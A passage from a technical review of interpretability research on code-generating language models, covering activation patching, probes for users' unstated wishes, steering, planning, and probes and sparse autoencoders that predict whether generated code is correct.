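2. The source prompt asks for the largest number divisible by two, in Python. The target prompt asks for the largest odd number, in Rust. Both end with "Write the function `pick(numbers)`". The different wording means that a successful patch can't just have copied the word "even".
3. She runs the target prompt and replaces the hidden states of its final sentence with those from the source run, at a chosen layer and every later layer. She repeats this for each starting layer.
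4. She prevents later tokens from attending to "the largest odd number", but leaves "Rust" readable. Otherwise the model could read the original task again while writing the program.
5. She runs the resulting program on lists such as 3, 8, 5, 2.

| Program's language | Result for 3, 8, 5, 2 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 5 | The patch moved neither the task nor the language |
| Rust | 8 | The task moved without the language |
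| Python | 5 | The language moved without the task |
| Python | 8 | Both moved |

If the task and the language both move, they may be inseparable, or the final sentence may contain both. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could average the source states over requests for the same task in Python, Java, Go and JavaScript. If the model represents the task separately, the average should keep the task but no longer favour Python, so more of the programs should be in Rust and return 8.

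She would also need to run step 4 without the patch. If the model can no longer write the program for odd numbers, the final sentence doesn't hold enough information about the task, so patching it is unlikely to work. As another control, she would patch in a Python request for the largest odd number, which should still lead to a program that returns 5. If it doesn't, the patch is damaging the model rather than moving a task.

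A program is also much longer than a translated word. The even and odd versions could be identical up to `n % 2`, which comes many tokens after the patched sentence, and a small effect from the patch might not change the finished program. The researcher could give the model the shared code up to `n % 2` and compare the probabilities it assigns to `== 0` and `!= 0`.

None of the interventions by Kargaran and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, or Rahman and colleagues, or in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, moved a programming task from one language to another. They removed neurons, changed how a call to `range` was written, improved yes-or-no answers, or steered a model between Python and C++.

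The experiment could also show how the model fills in requirements that the person left unstated, such as what to do when a list has no even numbers. For the list 3, 7, a typical Python answer crashes, while a typical Rust answer returns `None`. Suppose the source prompt's Python program crashes on this list, but the patched program is in Rust, finds the largest even number, and returns `None` here. The model would then have taken the stated part of the task from the patched states and the unstated part from Rust conventions.

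## Decoding what the user wants before the model answers

Studies of code usually vary the task and assume the user wants it done. Kwon's paired messages instead vary what the sender wants. In each message, someone shares an object they have made, such as a birdhouse. The messages don't involve programming, but Kwon's work comes closer than the code studies to reading a user's wishes from hidden states.

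### Recognition or criticism

Kwon wrote a pair of messages about each of 60 objects and read the hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model, just before it replied.

At layer 24 of 36, his probe correctly classified every message in phrasings it had not seen, while the bag-of-words classifier scored 48%. The probe's accuracy stayed at 98% or above up to the last layer. Probes also reached 100% on five other chat models, which had up to 14 billion parameters and came from four model families in all.

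The probe might be detecting an instruction rather than a wish, because in the earlier set only the senders who want criticism tell the model what to do, for example to be blunt. Kwon therefore wrote another set in which both kinds of sender give an instruction, such as "please just celebrate this with me". In four models, the probe scored between 89% and 100% on this set, depending on the model and layer. Bag-of-words rose to 69%, because requests for celebration and requests for criticism use different words. Neither set is perfect alone, but together they make it unlikely that the probe detects only the presence of an instruction.

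The information was also present before the models were trained to follow instructions. Kwon ran the test on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had only learned to predict text, and the probe scored 99% on both.

### Wishes that the message only implies

When a sender says "be blunt", the request states the wish. Unstated wishes are harder to decode and matter more for programming, because people leave out so many requirements. For a second set of messages, Kwon removed the stated wish and gave only context. The object might be a birthday present for the sender's mother, which he took to imply a wish for recognition, or going into a portfolio, which he took to imply a wish for criticism.

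The probe scored 87 to 95% across the six models, and 93% on the larger Qwen-32B. Bag-of-words scored 65%, so part of the answer could be predicted from the contexts' vocabulary alone. The contexts also differed in warmth, since a present for one's mother is a warmer subject than a portfolio. To separate warmth from the wish, Kwon wrote warm and neutral contexts for each wish, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Guessing would give 50%, and the probe scored 83% on Qwen-3B but only 63% on Llama-8B, so the evidence that it detects the wish rather than warmth is convincing for Qwen but fairly weak for Llama.

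The labels are also less reliable here. Someone giving a birdhouse as a birthday present may want to know that the roof leaks, so the probe has learned to match Kwon's judgment of what such a context normally implies rather than what a particular user wants. A model's guess about an unstated requirement in a program would have the same limitation.

### When the reply ignores the wish

Kwon then checked whether the models' replies respected the sender's wish for recognition. He counted a reply as ignoring the wish if it offered unrequested feedback, criticism or help, and he used a list of telltale phrases to score the replies. On a sample of 60 replies, these scores agreed 88% of the time with the majority of three human raters, including Kwon.

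| Model | Replies that respect the wish, by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe is equally accurate on all six models, so its accuracy does not predict which of them will follow the user's wish. In the first three, the probe decodes the wish from the hidden states, but the reply often goes against it. This resembles the third cause of a wrong program, where the model represents a requirement correctly but does not use it.

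The division into two groups of three is less clear than the table suggests. Each percentage comes from 60 messages, and the 95% confidence intervals for Qwen-3B and Qwen-14B overlap. Size doesn't explain the division either, since Mistral-7B did better than Qwen-14B. Kwon planned a test of one possible explanation and set the rule for judging it in advance. He predicted that two directions in the last layer would be more closely aligned in the models that followed the wish more often. One direction separates the two wishes, and the other separates openings that acknowledge the object from openings that offer feedback. The absolute cosines were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.00 for those models and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 for the others. Phi-3.5-mini, which followed the wish most often, had the lowest value. Kwon reported the test as inconclusive.

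### Steering towards recognition

The figures in the last column come from adding a direction to the hidden states during the reply. Kwon first subtracted the average hidden state for criticism from the average for recognition at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, and added the difference. This failed, and if anything the model offered more feedback than before. He then used the probe's own weights as the direction and moved the intervention to layer 30. At half strength, 82% of replies matched the user's wish, and at full strength 98% did. Anything stronger made the replies incoherent.

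The two directions can differ even though both separate the same messages. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the wish (1 or −1) plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The averages for the two wishes differ only in the first number, so their difference points along (1, 0). A good probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* makes this general point about linear classifiers and prefers averages for that reason, but Kwon's result favored the probe.

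Kwon says he did not establish which of his two changes mattered, but his sweep over layers seems to partly answer this because it uses the probe's direction at each layer.

| Model and layer | Probe accuracy | Replies that respect the wish when steered there |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, 11 | 76% | 60% |
| Qwen-3B, 24 | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen-3B, 28 | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen-3B, 33 | 98% | 88% |
| Llama-8B, 10 | 99% | 77% |
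| Llama-8B, 14 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-8B, 27 | 100% | 87% |

The probe's direction had almost no effect at layer 24 of Qwen, so changing the direction without changing the layer would not have been enough. It is unknown whether the difference of averages would have worked at layer 30.

The table also shows a lag in Qwen, where the wish is fully readable at layer 24 but steering starts to work only around layer 28. The lag is much less clear in Llama, where steering at layer 10 already raised the share from 57% to 77%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Kwon suggests that a model represents the wish first and only later routes it into the reply. He also notes that many properties might show such a lag, including ones that the model does act on, and that he had no such property for comparison.

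Telling the model outright what the sender wanted gave a share of 93%, and steering did about as well. A vaguer instruction to consider what the sender was looking for lowered the share to 45%, apparently because it prompted the model to help.

Kwon's own controls limit what the steering results can show. Across 24 messages, steering towards criticism rather than recognition produced 14 more replies with feedback from Qwen-3B and 16 more from Qwen-7B. None of 48 random directions of the same length matched these figures, but the best reached 13 and 15, so steering in a random direction can change the replies almost as much. The difference for Qwen-3B also fell from 14 to 4 when he allowed 100 tokens per reply instead of about 45, which matters for code generation because most useful functions are longer than 45 tokens.

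The direction also overrode explicit requests. When Kwon steered towards recognition on messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies offering feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. The most obvious explanation is that the direction suppresses feedback rather than representing what the user wants. Kwon rejects this because the direction is almost perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.13. The two directions therefore differ at that layer, but both could still reduce feedback through their effects on later layers, so this explanation remains plausible for the Qwen models. In a code model, the equivalent would be steering towards "return `None`" and getting a program that returns `None` even when the user had asked for an error.

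Results on other wishes were mixed. Kwon compared wanting to vent with wanting a solution, and steering Qwen-3B raised the rate at which its replies respected the wish to vent from 70% to 98%. However, a bag-of-words classifier scored 79% on those messages. He then compared wanting support with wanting help, using only messages that implied the wish. The probe scored 71 to 86%, against 57% for bag-of-words, but in the two models he steered, random directions changed the replies as much as the learned one.

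### What a version for code would need

Kwon is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment. He wrote nearly all the messages from templates. The probe correctly classified 23 messages written without templates, but he wrote those too. The steered models have at most 14 billion parameters.

The larger problem is that a user's requirements for a program are open-ended, and each one has to affect the right line of code. By contrast, a wish for recognition has only two values, which Kwon knew in advance, and a reply can respect it by leaving something out.

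However, Kwon's design would also work for a single requirement. One sender could say that months without even numbers are normal in their data, and another that such a month means the file is corrupt. Both would end with "Write the function `largest_even(numbers)`". Neither sender specifies what the function should do when the numbers are 3 and 7, but most programmers would return `None` for the first and raise an error for the second. A researcher could train a probe on these messages, as Kwon did with birthdays and portfolios, and then run the generated programs to check which ones behave as the context implies.

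### Whether hidden states register an unclear request

If the sender gives no such context, it helps to detect that something is missing. TiCoder relies on disagreement between generated programs, so it won't work if they all make the same wrong guess. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on deliberately underspecified programming tasks and found cases where the model settled on one wrong reading and gave no sign that the description allowed others.

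When asked to judge whether requirements were ambiguous, the models in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tended to flag ones that were merely complicated. They were also much worse at identifying or resolving the unclear part than at recognizing that a requirement was ambiguous.

A signal in the hidden states could help with both problems. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, 2025) looked for such a signal in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used factual questions, some of which lacked a detail such as a time or place. Their probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97% accuracy. In some cases a single number in the hidden state carried most of the signal, and the most important number was the same for both question sets.

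These probes may be detecting particular words or the length of the question rather than ambiguity itself. A clear question often contains words that an ambiguous one lacks, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over every token, including those words. Averaging can also make a single number in the hidden state depend on length. In many transformers, a few of these numbers are very large at the first token and small everywhere else. If such a number is 300 at the first token and near zero afterwards, its average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and about 20 for one of 15. Since adding a date or place makes a question longer, this could explain why one number is enough and why it is the same one in both sets. A better test would use questions of equal length and read the hidden state at the last token.

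Zhang and colleagues also steered the models from answering ambiguous questions to declining or asking for clarification. They built the steering direction by contrasting ambiguous questions the model had declined to answer with clear ones it had answered, so the direction may partly represent declining to answer.

Even a reliable probe of this kind would detect a property of the request, not what the user wants. It may also detect some gaps in a request better than others. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) tested invented words such as "structalade". Some had two separate meanings, and others were general terms covering several more specific ones. Hidden states shifted, especially in the middle layers, when a sentence made clear which of two meanings applied, but they hardly changed when a sentence narrowed a general term. The paper suggests that the general and specific words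 may have been too similar for a difference to show, or that the model leaves the general term unresolved if the detail doesn't affect what it writes next.

Requests for code can be ambiguous or incomplete, and the difference matters. "Remove duplicates" is ambiguous because it has two readings that give different results on ordinary lists. "The largest even number" has only one reading, but it doesn't specify what should happen when a list has no even numbers. If the results for invented words carry over to code, incompleteness will be harder to find in the hidden states than ambiguity. Users are also less likely to notice it.

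### Whether the model will follow an instruction

Other probes predict whether a model will follow an instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, combined the same 100 writing tasks with five types of instruction that a program could check, such as avoiding certain words or ending with a given sentence. They trained probes to make this prediction from the hidden states of four chat models before each response began.

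On new tasks, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.88. On a type of instruction missing from the training data, it was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing, and training on 25 types instead of five did not help. This may be because the types differ in difficulty. For example, Phi-3-mini always succeeded at using a word the required number of times, so a probe could predict success on any task with that instruction just by recognising the type, but this would not work for a new type. Heo and colleagues instead suggest that the models may represent success differently for each type.

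Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while random directions lowered it. When the researchers varied the prompts, they found that the direction tracked a prompt's phrasing more than the difficulty of its task or instruction. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that internal states helped somewhat in predicting subtler failures but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

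These probes predict whether the model's own upcoming response will comply with the instruction. A probe could predict failure from a hidden state that doesn't represent what the instruction asks for. Di Cicco's probe for whether a program will pass its tests has the same limitation.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of robots, comes closer to decoding the request itself. A probe tries to identify which object the robot should select, and the researchers then check whether the robot carries out the instruction. Two models attempted each of 36 instructions 20 times, and higher probe scores went with higher success rates. The study can make this comparison because it measures the content of the request separately from the outcome. A code study could do the same by decoding "even" or "odd" from the request and then running the program. However, the robot result is a correlation,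 and an easy instruction could raise both the probe score and the success rate.

### Whether the model has a plan for later tokens

Researchers also test whether a model's hidden states before it answers already contain information about the answer. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a whole response, such as its length, from the prompt's hidden states, and treated success as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) objects that prediction is not enough, because a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has predictable output but needs no plan. The paper counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and the words leading up to it.

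In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and asked for the second. Probes could predict the final rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The signal generally grew with model size in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. On ordinary text, however, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

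They then patched the hidden state at the line break. If the first line ended in "fright", they inserted the state from a run where it ended in "fear" and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the patch changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, with a wide interval of 48 to 78% because there were only five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B. In the larger of these models, patching the rhyming word worked. These models apparently used that word throughout the second line and made little use of the information at the line break, even though it was readable there.

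Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect in Gemma. Ma and Rui list code completion as still to be tested. Their result suggests caution when reading a user's intent from the last token of a request. The intent might be readable there, but the model may take it from the earlier words as it writes.

The closest study on code is *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025). They took 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve and looked for sparse autoencoder features that promote a token the model writes later. They counted such a feature as a plan if suppressing it removed the later token from the program and changed both the next token and some of the tokens in between. By this standard, the model planned in 13 problems and improvised in 11. The other 36 were inconclusive, in some cases because the later token was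 already in the prompt or because suppression produced nonsense.

In one problem, the model had to write a program that sorts a list of tuples by their second value. Python counts from zero, so the answer contains `key=lambda x: x[1]`. Features that promote "1" were already active just before the model wrote the comma that precedes this argument. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second value. In another problem, the program had to form the largest possible number from some digits. Suppressing features for "sort" led the model to start a different algorithm, which failed the tests.

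The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the right token and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong token's features corrected the program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training helps the model choose between plans but doesn't create its ability to plan. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but 13 planned problems and one small model are too little evidence to establish it.

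Such plans are also probably short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that when models reasoned step by step in words, probes usually included the right token in their top five guesses for only the next two positions.

A plan for "1" is a plan for the model's own output, but in the sorting problem it also matches something the user asked for, since the 1 in `x[1]` makes the program use the second value. The feature might represent that requirement, or only the digit. A researcher could check by asking for the third value instead. If the feature represents only the digit, it should become inactive and a feature for "2" should become active. If it represents the requirement, it should also be active for "second value" in a language that counts from one, such as Lua, where the program needs a 2.

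## Predicting from hidden states whether code will be correct

The most active line of work on the internals of code generation tries to predict whether a program will pass its tests. This is easier to label than intent because a computer can produce the labels by running the programs. Good predictions would help developers decide which programs to review first. Researchers can train a probe to predict the result from the request, before the model has written anything, or from the finished program.

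### Before the model writes anything

Di Cicco predicted correctness before a model wrote any code. He gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small chat model, 444 problems from LiveCodeBench and read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model then wrote one program per problem, and 178 passed. A probe on the hidden states predicted which programs would pass with an AUC of 0.881, or 0.842 after he removed the effect of prompt length. Using prompt length alone, more flexible classifiers predicted no better than a simple one.

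If the model attempts one problem ten times, all ten attempts start from the same hidden state, even if four pass and six fail. A probe on that state can therefore learn only which problems the model tends to solve, and the obvious thing for it to detect is difficulty. Di Cicco used problems from easy, medium and hard tiers and did not control for difficulty.

An invented example shows how well a probe could score by detecting only problem difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy and the model solves 70% of them, while the other half are hard and it solves 10%. The overall pass rate is 40%, as in Di Cicco's data. Easy problems then account for 87.5% of the passes but only 25% of the failures. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy or hard ranks a random pass above a random failure 66% of the time and ties them 31% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.81.

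Hidden states contain information about how difficult a problem is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the best probe's predictions correlated at 0.81 with human difficulty ratings for problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on LiveCodeBench to predict whether at least one of a model's five attempts would pass. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 across six model settings. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored between 0.64 and 0.86. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be available from the wording, perhaps because some words indicate the type of problem.

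Difficulty for a model differs from difficulty for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on about 4,000 mathematics contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. Still, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did. So probes trained on a model's results detect more than human difficulty, at least in mathematics.

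The signal also weakened when the model reasoned for longer, possibly because more of the outcome then depends on what the model generates after the prompt. On other mathematics problems, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level from low to high increased its success rate from 87% to 92% but lowered the probe's AUC from 0.78 to 0.64. Current coding models often reason at length, so Di Cicco's result for a small model that answers directly may not apply to them.

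Two other things could have helped his probe. He limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so the model would tend to fail problems that need long answers, even if it could otherwise solve them. The model may also have seen some of the problems in training. Lugoloobi and colleagues split LiveCodeBench by each model's release date to limit this, but Di Cicco does not describe a similar precaution. He could test the difficulty explanation with his existing data by calculating the AUC within each tier.

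A probe that only detects difficulty can still be useful for some purposes. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose a model for each mathematics problem, and on one benchmark they matched the strongest model's accuracy at 70% lower cost. But a researcher can't learn from a request's difficulty whether the user wanted even or odd numbers.

### After the program is written

A probe applied to the hidden states of a finished program can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) introduced OPENIA, a classifier trained on these states, and examined which layers and tokens are most informative. AUTOPROBE, from *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025), instead learns how much weight to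 give each hidden state and predicts from the weighted states. It can be trained to predict whether the code works or only whether it compiles, which is much further from what a user wants.

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) found a direction for correctness by contrasting the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks. Ranking programs by this direction worked better than ranking them by the probability the model gave them or by the confidence it stated when asked. In the best cases, the direction picked the correct program from four candidates 41 to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing.

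This result came from one way of finding the direction. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tried many others on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). The original study used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired programs vary most. That direction misses correctness if something else, such as length, varies more. Subtracting the average hidden state for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones generally worked better, although it also captures anything else that systematically differs between them.

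On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use external libraries, the original method picked the correct program 40 to 43% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71 to 77% when the method used the difference of averages, averaged hidden states over the whole program, and used prompts that didn't mention correctness. On HumanEval, using only the last token's hidden state often worked better than averaging over the whole program.

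The improved direction transferred poorly to BigCodeBench from other tasks. When the researchers computed it from the simpler problems of MBPP+, accuracy fell to between 36 and 41% for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. When they used tasks written by a language model, accuracy was 16 to 28%, mostly worse than guessing. The direction transferred much better from MBPP+ to HumanEval, which also has short, self-contained problems, with accuracies of up to 79%. A developer using such a direction would therefore need labelled programs similar to the ones under review.

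The paired programs differ in more than correctness. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The correct program uses a comprehension, while the incorrect one uses a loop and goes through the odd positions. A direction computed from such pairs might partly separate comprehensions from loops.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tried to remove these differences by planting small bugs in correct programs, for example by changing `==` to `!=`. They kept 27,928 buggy programs from BigCodeBench, all of which failed a test, and had another model rewrite some of them in a different style while keeping the bug. A direction computed from these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind well, but it did not help choose among programs models had written for the benchmark. The researchers conclude that isolating the bug does not help. Another possible explanation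 is that planted bugs are unlike the mistakes models make.

### Holding difficulty fixed in diffusion models

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) controlled for problem difficulty by comparing only attempts at the same problem. They studied six diffusion language models. Unlike the models discussed so far, these start with a partly masked program and fill in or revise many positions over a series of steps. A signal about correctness could therefore appear while the whole program can still change.

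For each problem with at least one passing and one failing attempt, they calculated how often a probe scored the passing attempt higher. This measure, the AUC, ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across models, taking the best result for each. Difficulty can't explain this, because both attempts were at the same problem. The probe also worked on programs that differed only by a small edit, such as `<` instead of `<=`, although DiffuCoder's AUC was then only 0.67 to 0.69. So a probe can read something about correctness from the hidden states of finished programs, beyond how hard the problem was and how the code looks.

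The model's own confidence was about as informative as the probe. For DiffuCoder, the probe's AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a measure of how concentrated the model's token probabilities were. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which is not a diffusion model, the probe's AUC was 0.677, lower than the 0.703 from the probability the model gave its program. This conflicts with the finding by Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues that hidden states were better, but the two studies used different tasks and ways of reading the states. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and the researchers picked the best layer using the same scores they reported.

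Adding the direction during generation did not produce better code. In one experiment on 30 tasks, DiffuCoder solved 15 without intervention, 14 when the researchers pushed it towards "passing", and 5 when they pushed it towards "failing". They suggest that the direction is too general to fix the code, since one program needs a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm.

### How sparse autoencoders learn features

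These probes learn from labelled programs. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers look afterwards for any that are related to correctness. It turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature strengths a, then uses them to build an approximation x̂:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the approximation. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to minimise

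loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared error of the approximation. ‖a‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

For example, let λ be 1 and the hidden state be (3, 4). Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a loss of 2. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 also reproduces it exactly, at a loss of 1. If such states are common, training will favour the single feature. Researchers hope that these frequent combinations correspond to meaningful properties.

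The autoencoder's loss has no term for meaning, correctness or the model's output. Suppose correctness shifts the hidden state by 0.5 along some other direction. Leaving the shift out adds 0.25 to the squared error, whereas using an extra active feature to represent it adds 1 to the loss, so the total loss is lower without it. A probe trained on labelled examples could still use that shift.

### Looking for a correctness feature

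In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched for correctness features in Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose model. They used existing autoencoders for all 26 layers and 1,000 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the comment "# Solution:", and a program counted as correct if it passed all three tests. The model's pass rate was 29.9%. Like Di Cicco, they read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

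They selected features with two scores. The t-statistic compares how strong a feature is, when active, on problems the model solved and on problems it failed, and divides the difference by its standard error. The separation score compares how often the feature is active at all:

separation = share of solved problems where it is active − share of failed problems where it is active

For example, a feature active on 60% of solved problems and 38% of failed ones has a separation of 0.22, about equal to the best they found. A feature that is always active but stronger on failures would have a separation of zero but could still have a large t-statistic. They used the t-statistic to choose features for prediction and the separation score to choose features for steering.

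Their main claim about prediction is that one feature reliably detects incorrect code, with an F1 of 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that really are incorrect, with recall, the share of incorrect programs that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature's F1 is very slightly lower than that of a classifier that calls every program incorrect. Such a classifier has a recall of 1, and its precision is p, the share of programs that are incorrect, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). With a pass rate of 29.9%, p is 0.701 and the classifier's F1 is 1.402/1.701, or 0.824.

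| What the feature predicts | Version of the model | Reported F1 | F1 from always predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Base | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Correct | Base | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Incorrect | Instruction-tuned | 0.772 | 0.762 |

Tahimic and Cheng's table doesn't support their conclusion that models represent incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but have no comparable representation of correct code. The "correct" feature beats its baseline by more than the "incorrect" feature does, and it scores lower (0.504 versus 0.821) mostly because most of the programs failed.

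At the reported precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985, the feature would flag about 982 of 1,000 programs, including about 292 of the 299 correct ones, so it would be of little use as an alarm. A classifier can't raise its AUROC (also called AUC) just by guessing the larger class. The AUROC was about 0.6 for both features, so they carry a weak signal.

The anomaly explanation also conflicts with reading the feature at the last token of the prompt. No code exists at that point, so the feature cannot be responding to irregularities in the code. They report that error detection improved to an F1 of 0.986 at higher sampling temperatures, where the model chooses tokens more randomly. Temperature doesn't affect the hidden states of the prompt, so the feature's predictions would stay the same and only the labels would change as more programs failed. Labeling every program incorrect would give the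 same F1 if about 97% of them failed.

### What happens when the feature changes

Steering with the best "correct" feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At a pass rate of 29.9%, it would fix about 28 programs in every 1,000 and break about 44, lowering the pass rate overall. Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the other feature predicts an error. Since that feature flags almost every program, this would protect very few of the correct ones.

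They also ran an ablation, which removes a direction from the model permanently. For a direction d of length 1, they changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

new W = W − W dᵀ d

After this change, the model can no longer write anything along d. Removing the "correct" direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature unrelated to correctness. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents correctness. Without it, the model tended to write comments or nothing. The direction also promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers. It may simply be needed to start writing code.

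Removing the "incorrect" direction fixed 2.2% of errors, while removing the control feature fixed 5.5%. Evidently, some failed programs become correct after an unrelated change to the model, which makes the 4.04% fixed by steering less impressive. Removal and steering are different interventions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the results still show why a single control feature is not enough.

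Finally, Tahimic and Cheng measured attention at the layer they steered. Steering with the "correct" feature raised the share of attention on the tests by 14.6 percentage points, and steering with the "incorrect" feature lowered it by 12.7. Attention to the description fell by at most 8 points in both cases. They conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to tests rather than descriptions and recommend that prompts emphasise tests.

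This goes beyond what they measured. They recorded changes caused by steering, not a difference between normal successes and failures, and steering with the "incorrect" feature made the model repeat the digit 8. The tests in these prompts also contain information that the description lacks. In their sample prompt, the function's name, `min_cost`, appears only in the tests, and a program using any other name would fail. A better experiment would put the name in both places, then remove the tests or the description and see how many programs still pass.

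### Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

Tahimic and Cheng did not train an ordinary probe on the same hidden states, so their study can't show whether the autoencoder helped. In Google DeepMind's comparison on harmful prompts, linear probes did better than autoencoder features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, cite similar evidence on steering from a 2025 benchmark, *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. Miglani and colleagues' results suggest that even a probe should be compared with something simpler, such as the model's own confidence.

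Liu and Deng offer a partial defence of autoencoders. They argue that naming a feature from the texts that activate it doesn't show what the feature does. They instead examine its weights to see which output tokens it promotes and how it influences attention in the next layer. They then remove the feature by setting it to zero and check the effect. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature associated with a group of related tokens usually changed the score of its main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a comparable feature without that association changed the score by 0.02 to 0.13.

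This shows that features can have real effects on the output. However, the features were chosen because their weights pointed towards those tokens, so a larger effect on the same tokens is not surprising. The result also doesn't address the critics' main point, because an autoencoder feature can affect the output and still be a worse predictor than a probe. The best argument for autoencoders is that they can suggest properties nobody thought to label. For predicting whether code will pass tests, where labels are easy to get, a probe is the more sensible starting point.

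### Attribution graphs for each line of code

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, looked at how features influence one another instead of looking for a single correctness feature. They used circuit tracing, as Anthropic did to compare prompts in three languages, but with a separate transcoder for each feed-forward layer of Gemma-2-2B-IT. They built one attribution graph for each line of code. Besides features and tokens, its nodes include error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. An edge from one feature to another has the weight

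influence = strength of the sending feature × match between what it writes and what the receiving feature reads

If a feature has strength 2 and the match is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the feature that reads it. The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

He and colleagues removed nodes with little influence on the next token. They then summarised each graph with measures such as size, density and how much influence passes through its busiest node, and trained a classifier to predict whether the line was correct. The table gives AUROCs.

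| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.622 | 0.571 |
| Java | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.593 |
| C++ | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.722 |
| Best other method | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |

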